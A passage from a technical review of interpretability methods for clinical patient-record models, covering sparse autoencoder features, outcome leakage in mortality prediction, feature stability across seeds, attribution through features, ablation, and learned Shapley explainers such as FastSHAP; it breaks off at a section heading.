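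In layer 6 of the MIMIC-IV model, SAE feature 2187 responds most often to troponin values in the top fifth, which account for 30% of its activations. It also responds to a high white blood cell count and to electrolyte replacement. Of all 3,072 features, it was the strongest single predictor of death. Feature 696, also in layer 6, responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination that doctors use to sedate patients on ventilators.

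The invented patient's record contains the token LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5, so it might activate feature 2187. Sainsbury and colleagues label this feature "Elevated troponin with leukocytosis" (leukocytosis is a high white cell count). The token counts show that the feature responds to each of these results, but not that it responds more strongly when a patient has both. It could instead represent any badly abnormal blood test.

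The study's measure of coherence cannot show whether a feature represents a single concept. At layer 6 on INSPECT, 92.2% of features had more than half of their activations in one category, and 61.9% had more than 80%, but the categories are as broad as "laboratory results" or "medications". A feature that responded to high troponin, low sodium and a normal platelet count would score as fully coherent, although no single concept connects the three. Sainsbury and colleagues acknowledge that coherence within a category is a weaker property than monosemanticity.

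The measure can also penalise a good feature. A feature for septic shock would respond to laboratory results, antibiotics and a diagnosis code, so its activations would be spread over three categories. If one category makes up more than half of all tokens, a feature that activates at random will usually pass the 50% test. Sainsbury and colleagues do not report how random features would score.

### Testing whether context matters

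In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) developed a test that could help with feature 2187. They studied a two-layer transformer with 2.2 million parameters, trained to fill in hidden diagnoses in the histories of 502,383 UK Biobank participants. Each history lists only the first occurrence of each diagnosis. They trained a JumpReLU SAE with 4,096 features on each layer, and 7,712 of the 8,192 features were active at least once.

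A feature that responds to acid reflux will seem related to gastritis even if the model ignores gastritis, because many patients have both. Antal and colleagues therefore calculate how often a context b, such as a gastritis diagnosis, should accompany the feature by default:

$$Q(b) = \sum_t \pi_t\,B_t(b)$$

Here π_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on diagnosis t, and B_t(b) is how often b accompanies t in the whole cohort. If the observed rate is close to Q, the apparent context comes from the diagnoses themselves.

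For one feature, 98.6% of the activation fell on reflux, and 99.6% was in patients who also had gastritis or duodenitis, compared with the 31.2% expected from the usual overlap between the conditions. The feature therefore stands for reflux in patients with one of these other conditions. Editing the records supported this reading. Adding an earlier gastritis code activated the feature in 98.4% of 128 histories. In the opposite test, the researchers could remove such a code from only 42 of 128 histories, and the feature switched off in about 41 of those.

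The same approach would show whether a high white cell count accompanies feature 2187 more often than it accompanies high troponin in general.

Another of their features responds to self-reported diagnoses dated 1 July, which the biobank seems to fill in when the real date is missing. Moving these diagnoses to 15 June switched the feature off every time, and moving other diagnoses to 1 July switched it on in 90.6% of cases. The model did not receive the source of each diagnosis, so it learned this sign of self-reporting from the date alone. A doctor might mistake this for a seasonal pattern of disease, and an engineer would want to know about it before using the model in another country.

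Antal and colleagues chose these examples by hand, and many features are simpler. They searched for short rules, such as "the diagnosis is reflux and the patient has gastritis", that predict when each feature is active. They scored the rules with a correlation that is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. Of the 7,167 features with enough activity to test, 2,037 matched rules about single diagnoses or similarly simple events, with a median score of 1.00. The median was 0.51 for rules that combined an event with the patient's other diagnoses, and 0.32 for rules that also used their order. Rules involving other diagnoses covered 16.0% of features in the first layer and 33.3% in the second, so context matters more in the deeper layer here too.

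The researchers got features that were easier to describe than the SAE's by treating each number in the activation as a feature and counting it as active only when it was unusually large. The median score was 0.751 for these features and 0.699 for the SAE's. But the large values preserved only 19% of the variance, while the SAE preserved more than 99%. The main benefit of the SAE in this small model is therefore that its features account for nearly everything in the activation.

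### Syndromes and the official classification of diseases

Hospitals record diagnoses with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of codes that they also use for billing. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines whether a model of patient records organises medicine the way the ICD does. The researchers trained SAEs on a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV patient records and used a language model to interpret the features.

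They report that the features form an ontology, or system of concepts, distinct from the ICD and organised by how common each feature is. They also found single features that may match known syndromes, which are sets of signs and symptoms that tend to occur together.

Features that differ from the ICD are not necessarily faulty. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that ICD codes may be finer than the concepts a model can distinguish, and that staff copy some codes from earlier visits or add them for billing. Grouping things that happen together can also help a model predict events. For example, FlatASCEND's sedation feature groups drugs that patients on ventilators receive for many different diseases.

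The workshop study found that its features agreed with held-out phenotypes, which are groups of patients defined by ICD codes. This is useful evidence that the features track real conditions, but weaker evidence about what each feature means, because a feature that responded only to insulin orders would also agree well with a diabetes phenotype.

The researchers then used activation patching to study how the syndrome features arise. This involves copying all or part of an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring what changes later in the network. Suppose one early feature responds to fever and another to low blood pressure. If copying their activity into a different patient's run activates a later feature for sepsis, that feature can depend on the first two.

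Using patching, the study found measurable effects of earlier features on later ones, and it describes the syndrome features as built from simpler ones. Patching is better evidence for this than finding that the features are often active together, since both could be responding to the same token. Like successful steering, patching does not prove that the model normally works this way.

### Outcome leakage

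If SAE features capture the information a model encodes about a patient, they should predict outcomes about as well as the raw activations. Sainsbury and colleagues tested this by predicting death. They averaged each feature over all the tokens in a record and trained a logistic regression on the averages, then did the same with the raw activations. They trained a third regression only on counts of each token.

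The results depend on how much of the record the models receive. Near the end of a stay, a record may contain an order for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment. If a model uses these events to predict death, its prediction reflects a decision that doctors have already made. This is outcome leakage, the use of information that would not be available when someone needed the prediction.

Diagnosis codes cause the same problem, because hospitals finalise them after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on MIMIC-IV using only the diagnosis codes from each admission. Logistic regression predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.976. The codes it associated most strongly with death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

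The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used diagnosis codes from that admission.

Explanations can reveal leakage through obvious codes such as "brain death", but some signs of leakage are harder to recognise. The code for a minor corneal injury was the 17th most important in Ramadan and colleagues' XGBoost model. They suggest that doctors tend to document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death.

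To limit leakage, Sainsbury and colleagues cut off intensive-care records after 48 hours. For outpatients, they used one year of records to predict death within three years. Such a cutoff works only if each event's timestamp shows when staff could have known about the event. MIMIC-IV lacks such timestamps for diagnosis codes, although these codes make up only 1.5% of FlatASCEND's tokens in that dataset.

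### SAE features compared with raw activations

The table gives the AUROC for predicting death from layer 6.

| Dataset | Part of the record used | SAE features | Raw activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | All | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU-CRD | All | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU-CRD | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
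| INSPECT | All | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

SAE features do best on every dataset with the full record. With the leakage-safe records, they do worse than raw activations on every dataset, and worse than token counts on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT. The INSPECT numbers are imprecise because the comparison includes only 41 deaths. On eICU-CRD, the difference between features and raw activations is too small to be meaningful (confidence intervals 0.843–0.903 and 0.857–0.903).

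SAE features can do better than raw activations, even though an SAE cannot add information to an activation, probably because both are averaged over the tokens in a record. Suppose a record has 200 tokens and one of them is an order for comfort care. A feature that responds only to this order has a small positive average for this patient and an average of exactly zero for patients without the order, so a classifier can easily separate them. In the raw activations, the order shifts the average only slightly, and the other 199 tokens can hide the shift. Once the cutoff removes such events, the prediction depends on many weaker signs, some of which the SAE loses by keeping only 16 features per token.

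Averaging also discards the order of events. Yeo and colleagues address timing with "temporal island" features, each of which has a learned extent in time.

The near-perfect scores may have a simpler explanation. FlatASCEND has a token for death. Sainsbury and colleagues state that they excluded it from the token counts, but they describe no such step for the other two methods. If the token remained in the full records, one feature that responded to it would be enough to identify nearly every patient who died.

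The close result on eICU-CRD is the best evidence that SAE features can preserve most of the useful information, but the setting was unusual because the transformer had learned only from MIMIC-IV, while the SAE and the classifier were trained on eICU-CRD. *FlatASCEND*, a companion paper (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026), reports that a version of the model with 220 tokens predicted the next event with a perplexity of 6.3 on MIMIC-IV and 776 on eICU-CRD. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. Guessing evenly among all 220 tokens would give 220, so the model did worse than guessing on eICU-CRD. Its raw activations still contained enough information to predict death with an AUROC of 0.880, but the small gap between raw activations and SAE features might not remain in a model adapted to those hospitals. Brief further training on eICU-CRD reduced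 the perplexity to 27.4.

Antal and colleagues lost less by training their classifier on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its feature values. The decoder is linear, so a classifier with weights w on a reconstruction can be rewritten in terms of the features z:

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot (W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}) = (W_{dec}^{\top}w)\cdot z + w \cdot b_{dec}$$

The score doesn't change, but each feature now has its own weight. Researchers used this method to identify treatment-resistant depression, which they defined by repeated changes of antidepressant. Of 14,905 eligible people, 968 met the definition. The reconstructions had an average precision of 0.124, compared with 0.127 for the raw activations and 0.111 for a model using conventional summaries of each person's history. Random guessing would score about 0.065.

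The interpretable version therefore lost almost no performance, and the confidence intervals overlap. However, there was little performance to lose, since the classifier's AUROC was only 0.643. The histories also included diagnoses made after the drug changes, so the test does not measure how well the model could forecast resistance. Some of the weight falls on features of the records themselves, including one for events dated between 1997 and 2005.

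### The weakness on length of stay

Sainsbury and colleagues found that SAE features predicted how long patients stayed less well than raw activations did, using full records. On INSPECT, SAE features had an R² (the share of the variation that a model predicts) of 0.133, compared with 0.673 for raw activations. The difference was larger on a private set of diabetes records, with a gap of 0.908, but only about 0.025 on both intensive-care datasets.

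They suggest that TopK keeps the large values that represent distinct events, such as receiving a drug to raise blood pressure, and discards small values that together represent an amount. If so, allowing more active features should help. They tried this on INSPECT.

| Active features per token | AUROC for death | R² for length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.929 | 0.133 |
| 64 | 0.938 | 0.069 |
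| 128 | 0.960 | −0.152 |

Length-of-stay predictions worsened as the SAE kept more features. Sainsbury and colleagues take this as evidence that discarding information does not fully explain the weakness, which they describe as specialisation by task. But the result also counts against their explanation that the small discarded values contain the missing amounts.

Overfitting is another possible cause. A model that predicted the average stay for every patient would have an R² of about zero, so a negative value suggests that the regression learned patterns that did not hold for new patients. The regression had 3,072 inputs when using SAE features and 384 when using raw activations. Testing it with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a regression can fit its training data, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

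### What one can say about a single feature

Sainsbury and colleagues trained the INSPECT SAEs from three random seeds to test whether the features depend on chance. They paired features across runs and counted a pair as a match when the cosine similarity between the two features' directions was above 0.7. At layer 6, 21% of features matched across all the runs. Agreement fell with depth, from 42.3% at layer 0 to 19.8% at layer 9.

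The threshold is fairly lenient. In the earlier two-number example, the combined heart-and-kidney direction has a similarity of 0.71 with the heart direction, so the two would count as the same feature.

Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that agreement between seeds is low because FlatASCEND is small and has a narrow vocabulary. They compare their figure with a result from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which found that 30% of features were shared across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. The type of SAE may matter as much as the size of the model, since Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs, the type used on FlatASCEND, depend more on the seed than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, even when both have the same number of active features.

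The results from UK Biobank also make model size a less convincing explanation. Antal and colleagues' transformer is about a sixth the size of FlatASCEND, yet 36.8% of its features recurred in all three SAE runs and 53.0% in at least two. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 21%, because Antal and colleagues excluded rarely active features and matched the rest partly by which diagnoses activated them. Features for simple events were the most stable, with 77.2% recurring in at least two runs.

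Parts of a dictionary can be reproducible even when individual features agree poorly between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually, but groups of them often covered the same subspace, or set of directions, in different runs.

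For example, one SAE might learn (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as separate directions for heart, kidney and lung damage. Another might learn (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No direction from the first SAE has a similarity above 0.67 with any from the second, so none would match under the 0.7 threshold, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The claim that the model represents organ damage in this space would therefore hold for both SAEs, even though only the first has a "kidney feature".

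The evidence on FlatASCEND's troponin feature shows only that one SAE trained on MIMIC-IV had a feature that responded to high troponin and some other signs of illness, and that its activity was associated with death. The 21% figure comes from INSPECT, so it does not show how likely this feature is to reappear. Sainsbury and colleagues also chose their examples because they were concentrated in one category, so they are tidier than a typical feature. They used an intervention called delta mode to investigate the separate question of whether the model uses its features.

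Before reporting a feature by name, an engineer should train several SAEs and check that the feature recurs. Of the ten features that Antal and colleagues selected to explain the depression classifier, seven recurred in at least one other run. One of the other three responds to diagnoses recorded in primary care and has the third-largest weight of the ten. This suggests that the classifier's score depends partly on where a diagnosis was recorded, which would matter if another health system used the model, but the feature appeared in only one of the three runs.

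## Tracing features back to table fields and forward to predictions

The label of FlatASCEND's troponin feature summarises which tokens tend to activate the feature across many records. Even if the feature recurred in every training run, its label would not explain any one patient's risk estimate. For that, researchers also need to know how much each field in the patient's record contributed to the feature and how much the feature changed the estimate.

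A feature can be most active somewhere other than the input that caused it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a "Despair" feature in an image model that was most active on a patch of background floor. Tracing the activity back through the model showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the image had caused it. The same can happen with patient records because activations mix information from many tokens. A heart-damage feature might be most active at the MoCA score, the last entry in the record, even though the troponin result caused it.

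A feature's effect on the output is also hard to predict from what activates it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that the encoder's weights determine what switches a feature on, while the decoder's direction determines what the feature adds to the activation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activity matched a concept often failed to steer a model towards it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared descriptions based on activating text with descriptions based on effects. The first were better at predicting what activates a feature and the second at predicting its effects, often by a wide margin. A feature that responds to high troponin could therefore raise the predicted risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

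### The chain rule from fields to features to output

The chain rule of calculus connects all the steps. Let x_k be one number in the input embeddings, h the activation at the SAE's layer, z_i the value of feature i, and f the output. The effect of the input on the feature is

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_k} = \sum_m \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_m}\cdot\frac{\partial h_m}{\partial x_k}$$

The derivative ∂z_i/∂h_m equals the encoder weight between h_m and the feature when the feature is active, and zero when it is inactive. The other factor is the language model's gradient, which standard software computes.

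The effect of the feature on the output is the slope of the output along the feature's decoder direction:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = \sum_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_m}\cdot W_{dec,mi}$$

Multiplying the two effects and summing over features gives the slope of the output for each input number. Multiplying that slope by the input number turns it into a contribution, as in gradient times input. A field's score is the sum over all the numbers in all its tokens:

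$$\Phi_{\text{field}} = \sum_{k \in \text{field}} x_k \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_k}$$

The SAE runs on every token, so the sum over i covers every active feature at every position in the record.

Suppose a simplified model reads three fields, every step is linear, and the SAE has two active features. The first three rows show how much each field contributes to each feature's value.

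| | Heart damage | Kidney failure | Score for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Troponin | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Creatinine | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Feature's value | 2.0 | 1.0 | |
| Change in risk per unit | 0.15 | 0.20 | |
| Feature's contribution to risk | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 in total |

Troponin's score is 1.6 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.26. The field scores and the feature scores each add up to 0.50, so they divide the same total in two ways. The table also shows how much of each field's score passes through each feature. Of creatinine's 0.15, 0.12 passes through the kidney failure feature and 0.03 through the heart damage feature. Ordinary attribution would not show this split.

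Mamalakis and colleagues, who apply this method to cognitive decline, write the formula with an importance score ψ_i for each feature:

$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i \cdot \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_k}$$

This agrees with the chain rule only if ψ_i is a slope. Most of the six attribution methods produce contributions, which already include the feature's value, so the formula counts that value twice. In the example, it would use 0.30 and 0.20 instead of 0.15 and 0.20. Multiplying by the inputs would then give the fields scores of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.18, which total 0.80 instead of 0.50. Dividing each contribution by the feature's value first would correct this.

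Real models are nonlinear, so the scores describe only small changes around one patient's record. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends treating high scores as a shortlist to check by experiment.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation as a reconstruction plus an error term:

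$$h = \hat{h} + \epsilon$$

The model uses both the reconstruction and the error term, but a trace through the features covers only the reconstruction. Suppose the trace gives troponin a score of 0.26, while gradient times input, calculated without the SAE, gives it 0.31. The difference of 0.05 is the part of troponin's effect that passed through the error term. Researchers can calculate this gap for every field, and a large gap would suggest that the named features don't account for the prediction.

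A small error in the activation can have a large effect on the output, because SAE training weights all squared errors equally, regardless of how much they affect the prediction. Marks and colleagues' SAEs left 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Removing the error terms from the main stream of activations between layers severely disrupted the model. FlatASCEND's SAE leaves 15.2% of the variance unexplained at layer 6 on INSPECT.

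Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) encountered the same limit in *Circuit Tracing*, where they used transcoders to draw graphs of how features influence one another and the output. Error terms in these attribution graphs affect later features but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one ends there. When a request had scrambled spelling, nearly everything at the scrambled tokens was error, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The same could happen with a patient record unlike those used to train the dictionary.

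Their graphs also hold attention fixed, so they can show that information moved from the troponin token to the end of the record, but not why the model attended to that token. Ablation tests still gave the graphs some support. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature.

### INTERVenE and named clinical states

Attributions are easier to read when the input tokens have clinical names. In *INTERVenE*, Oded and Shahar (2026) trained small transformers on 39,954 MIMIC-IV admissions of patients with diabetes and kept another 8,562 for testing. The models use the first 48 hours of a stay to predict death and five complications over the next 12 days. A rule-based system first converts measurements into named states and trends, such as "high glucose" or "decreasing glucose". Each state or trend enters the model as two tokens,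 one for its start and one for its end.

Oded and Shahar interpret the version that processes the whole record at once. Beside each of its blocks, they trained a transcoder to predict the output of the block's MLP. The transcoders explain about 97% of the variance, but putting them into the model would still change its predictions. The researchers instead add a term that equals zero:

$$y_{\text{used}} = y_{\text{true}} + \left(\hat{y} - \mathrm{sg}(\hat{y})\right)$$

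Here y_true is the MLP's output and ŷ is the transcoder's. The function sg, or stop-gradient, makes the software treat a number as a constant when it calculates gradients. If the MLP outputs 0.80 and the transcoder 0.78, the model uses 0.80 + (0.78 − 0.78), which is still 0.80, so the prediction stays the same. The gradient calculation treats the second 0.78 as a constant but lets the first vary, so the software can measure how the predicted risk would respond to a change in the transcoder's features.

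The score for token t multiplies each feature's value by this gradient and adds up the results over all layers L and features j:

$$\mathrm{contrib}_t = \sum_L \sum_j f_L(t,j)\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{risk}}{\partial f_L(t,j)}$$

This method measures how features affect the output, but it does not trace them back to the input. It assigns everything at a token's position to that token, although attention has already mixed in information from other tokens. Part of the score for a low level of albumin, a blood protein, might therefore come from a creatinine result. Summing over layers can also count an effect more than once if an early feature acts through later ones. Oded and Shahar describe the scores as local sensitivities, not a complete account of a prediction.

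Very low albumin had the highest positive score for death, averaged over 300 test patients, followed by raised liver enzymes and increasing bicarbonate. A falling liver enzyme and treatment with long-acting insulin had negative scores. The ranking is clinically plausible, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory and have not tested whether the scores stay similar after retraining.

The clinical names did not improve predictions of the six outcomes. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.672 with the named states and 0.676 with bins based on standard deviations. Defining the names also takes expert work. Diabetes alone has 159 definitions, and another disease would need its own set. Age and sex have no tokens and enter each block by a separate route, so this method does not score them.

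### XNNTab and linear predictions from features

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) avoids the problem of reconstruction error by making the SAE part of the predictor. XNNTab is an ordinary neural network, not a language model, and it receives the columns of a table as numbers, without any text.

The researchers train the network, train an SAE on its last hidden layer, and then retrain the final layer to predict from the SAE's reconstruction. The decoder and the final layer are both linear, so they combine into a single set of weights, as in the UK Biobank test on depression.

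Each feature therefore has a fixed weight for each class before the final conversion to probabilities. Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct can no longer influence the prediction, so the loss is easy to measure as a drop in accuracy. On each of seven public, non-clinical tables, XNNTab's F1 score was within 0.01 of that of the same kind of network without an SAE. XGBoost did better on six of the seven.

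Elhadri and colleagues use rules instead of gradients to connect features with columns. For each feature, software looks for a simple rule that selects only cases with strong activity. One rule from the income data is "age at most 20.5 and at most 24.5 working hours a week". It covers 754 of the 1,758 people who strongly activate the feature (43%), so it misses most of the feature's strong activity. A complete explanation can also be long, since the average prediction used about three active features for spam, 29 for income and 115 for forest type.

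In XNNTab, the calculation from features to output is exact because the only non-linear step between them is the conversion to probabilities. A language model would have this property only if the SAE were placed just before a linear classifier. If the SAE is in a middle layer, later layers can combine its features in ways that fixed weights can't describe.

### Ablation, patching and delta mode

Gradients estimate what would happen if a feature changed. An intervention changes the feature and runs the rest of the model. Ablation usually sets the feature to zero, although some researchers use its average value. Patching gives it the value from another run, such as one in which the same patient has normal troponin. Marks and colleagues define the resulting indirect effect on an output m as

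$$\mathrm{IE} = m\left(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_{\text{patch}})\right) - m(x)$$

The notation "do" means the researcher sets the value by hand. Running the model separately for every feature takes too long, so the researcher estimates the effects by multiplying each feature's gradient by its change in value. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all features together. The estimates were accurate in most of Pythia-70M but too small in the earliest layers, where averaging gradients over ten steps improved them.

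Ablation can also repair a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. A hospital engineer might remove a model's dependence on one ward's recording habits the same way.

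Removing any active feature disturbs a model, so ablation needs a fair control. Liu and Deng selected features whose decoder directions pointed to a group of related output words. As a control for each, they used another feature active at the same position, with a change of the same size. Ablating the selected feature had the larger effect on its predicted word in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

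Sainsbury and colleagues tried ablation on FlatASCEND, a clinical model that generates future events for patients. Warfarin slows blood clotting and so raises a laboratory measure called INR. FlatASCEND partly reproduces this effect when it generates events for patients with and without the drug. The researchers ablated features that respond to high INR and checked whether the simulated effect of warfarin became smaller.

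The simplest way to ablate a feature is to set it to zero and replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, but this also introduces the SAE's error at every token. Delta mode adds only the change caused by the edit:

$$h' = h + \left(W_{dec}(z \odot m) + b_{dec}\right) - \left(W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}\right)$$

The mask m is 0 for ablated features and 1 for the rest. In the earlier two-number example, the activation was (2, 1), and an SAE with one active feature rebuilt it as (1.5, 1.5). Ablating that feature in the reconstruction leaves (0, 0). Delta mode leaves (0.5, −0.5), the part the SAE did not capture. When nothing is ablated, delta mode returns the original (2, 1), but the simpler method still changes it to (1.5, 1.5).

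Delta mode reduced the noise 86-fold, from ±0.43 to ±0.005 on the study's odds-ratio scale. The offsets in the formula cancel, so delta mode is equivalent to subtracting the ablated features from the original activation, as Liu and Deng do.

The warfarin results were still inconclusive. A negative number in the table means that the simulated effect of warfarin on INR shrank, as the researchers expected.

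| Layer and method | INR features | Random features, average | Random features, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, edited reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| 6, delta mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| 9, delta mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| 9, delta mode with scaled reduction | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

No result was statistically significant, because all fell within the range for random features. Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive because the INR features had a larger effect than the random average in three of the four tests. But in one of those three, the edited reconstruction, the change was in the wrong direction, so only the two tests at layer 9 fit the hypothesis.

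Even the largest change, −0.140, is hard to interpret. Warfarin's simulated effect was +0.052 in the companion paper. If it was similar here, the change would have reversed the effect, which looks more like general disruption than the loss of one drug's effect. The test also had little power. It used 10 to 20 random sets per experiment, and with 10, even a result more extreme than all of them would have a p-value of about 0.09.

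The researchers selected features by the tokens that activate them, which may be part of the problem. A feature that detects high INR values does not necessarily make the model generate them.

### Features near the selection cutoff

FlatASCEND's SAEs use TopK, which causes another problem for gradients. A feature that just misses the top K has a value and a slope of zero, so it looks irrelevant even though it may matter.

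In the two-number example with K = 1, the combined heart-and-kidney feature wins with a score of 2.12, ahead of heart damage with 2. If the patient's activation changes slightly, from (2, 1) to (2, 0.8), the combined feature's score falls to 1.98 and heart damage wins. The combined feature then drops to zero and heart damage jumps from zero to 2, changing the concept in the explanation. A gradient calculated before the change predicts only that the combined feature will fall by 0.14 and that heart damage will stay at zero.

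In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that such switches are common. Li set single features to zero in five pairs of public TopK SAEs for Pythia models. The selection of features in the next layer changed in 74 to 89% of cases, and features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in feature values. A standard attribution graph leaves out these switches because it keeps the original selection.

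Li's "margin graph" adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including the unselected ones, and then chooses the top K again. On the main pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in predicted feature values from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1.

Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the output. In a test of subject-verb agreement, the margin graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li traces this to the reconstruction error. When one feature replaces another, the decoded change is larger than the real change in the activation, and a change in the error term cancels the excess. The test kept the error term fixed, so the excess remained.

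The cutoff also helps explain why graphs differ between training runs. By combining one run's features, Li could reconstruct 85% of another run's graph, measured by its squared size, but only 47% using only the first run's selected features. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop.

These experiments used small general language models, so the rates may differ in clinical ones. The problem was much milder for the one pair of ReLU SAEs that Li tested, because ReLU features rise gradually from zero. The standard graph's median error for that pair was 0.075. An engineer with a TopK dictionary can avoid the approximation by changing the troponin field, rerunning the model and recomputing the features. In Li's test of 48 interventions on one token, exact recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, compared with 10.3 for the margin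 graph.

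## Attribution methods that are learned

The attribution methods described so far repeat their calculations for each patient. This is practical for one record, but Fan and colleagues estimated that KernelSHAP would need 300 hours for the patients in a single MIMIC-IV task. A learned attribution method does most of the computation in advance. Researchers train a second network, the explainer, on many records, and it can then score a new record in a single forward pass. They call this amortization because it spreads the computation used for training over all later explanations.

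Some explainers learn to estimate Shapley values, some learn to select a few fields that are enough to preserve the prediction, and others learn to merge the explanations of several existing methods. The training target affects how an explainer can go wrong.

### Shapley values as a regression problem

One way to train an explainer is to calculate Shapley values for thousands of patients and have a network reproduce them. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains the network without precalculated values by using the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem.

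Suppose each field has one score, and adding up the scores of the fields in a partial record should give the rise in the model's output over an empty record. When fields reinforce one another, no set of scores can match every partial record. Shapley values come closest:

$$\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \phi_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\varnothing)$$

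S is a random combination of fields, v(S) is the model's output for it, and v(∅) is the output for an empty record. With d fields, of which |S| are in the combination, the probability of drawing S is proportional to

$$p(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

This formula gives more weight to combinations that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With three fields, it makes all six partial records equally likely. The table compares the actual rises in risk for the three-field patient with the sums of the Shapley values calculated earlier.

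| Fields in the record | Actual rise in risk | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 | 0.097 |
| Troponin | 0.20 | 0.297 |
| Creatinine | 0.02 | 0.107 |
| Age and troponin | 0.30 | 0.393 |
| Age and creatinine | 0.10 | 0.203 |
| Troponin and creatinine | 0.35 | 0.403 |

All the sums are too high because the scores must add up to 0.50 for the full record and the fields have more effect together than separately. The squared errors still total only 0.041, compared with 0.092 if each field were given an equal share of the 0.50.

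KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for each patient. FastSHAP replaces the separate scores with the outputs of one network, φ_θ, and averages the same error over all patients x:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\Big(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_{\theta,i}(x)\Big)^2\right]$$

Each training step takes a patient, hides a random set of fields and runs the model on the rest. Suppose troponin and creatinine remain and the target is 0.35. If the explainer's scores for these two fields add up to 0.45, the step adjusts the network to lower their sum. Jethani and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the best explainer outputs exact Shapley values for every patient, provided its scores have the right total.

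A simple correction makes the scores add up to the right total. Suppose the total should be 0.50, but the explainer gives age 0.08, troponin 0.25 and creatinine 0.11, which add up to 0.44. The correction divides the missing 0.06 equally, so the scores become 0.10, 0.27 and 0.13. The corrected scores are always at least as close to the true Shapley values overall, although an individual score can get worse. Here creatinine moves further from its true value of 0.107.

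FastSHAP also needs a rule for hidden fields. By default, it uses a surrogate, another network trained to reproduce the model's predictions from incomplete records. An ideal surrogate outputs the model's average prediction for patients who share the visible values. This avoids unrealistic records, but the scores no longer reflect only the fields the model uses. Suppose a model uses only troponin, and patients with high troponin usually have high creatinine too. When troponin is hidden, a high creatinine value raises the surrogate's estimate, so creatinine gets part of the credit. An engineer could wrongly conclude that the model uses creatinine. FastSHAP can also be trained with other rules, such as replacing hidden values with averages.

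### Accuracy, speed and the cost of training

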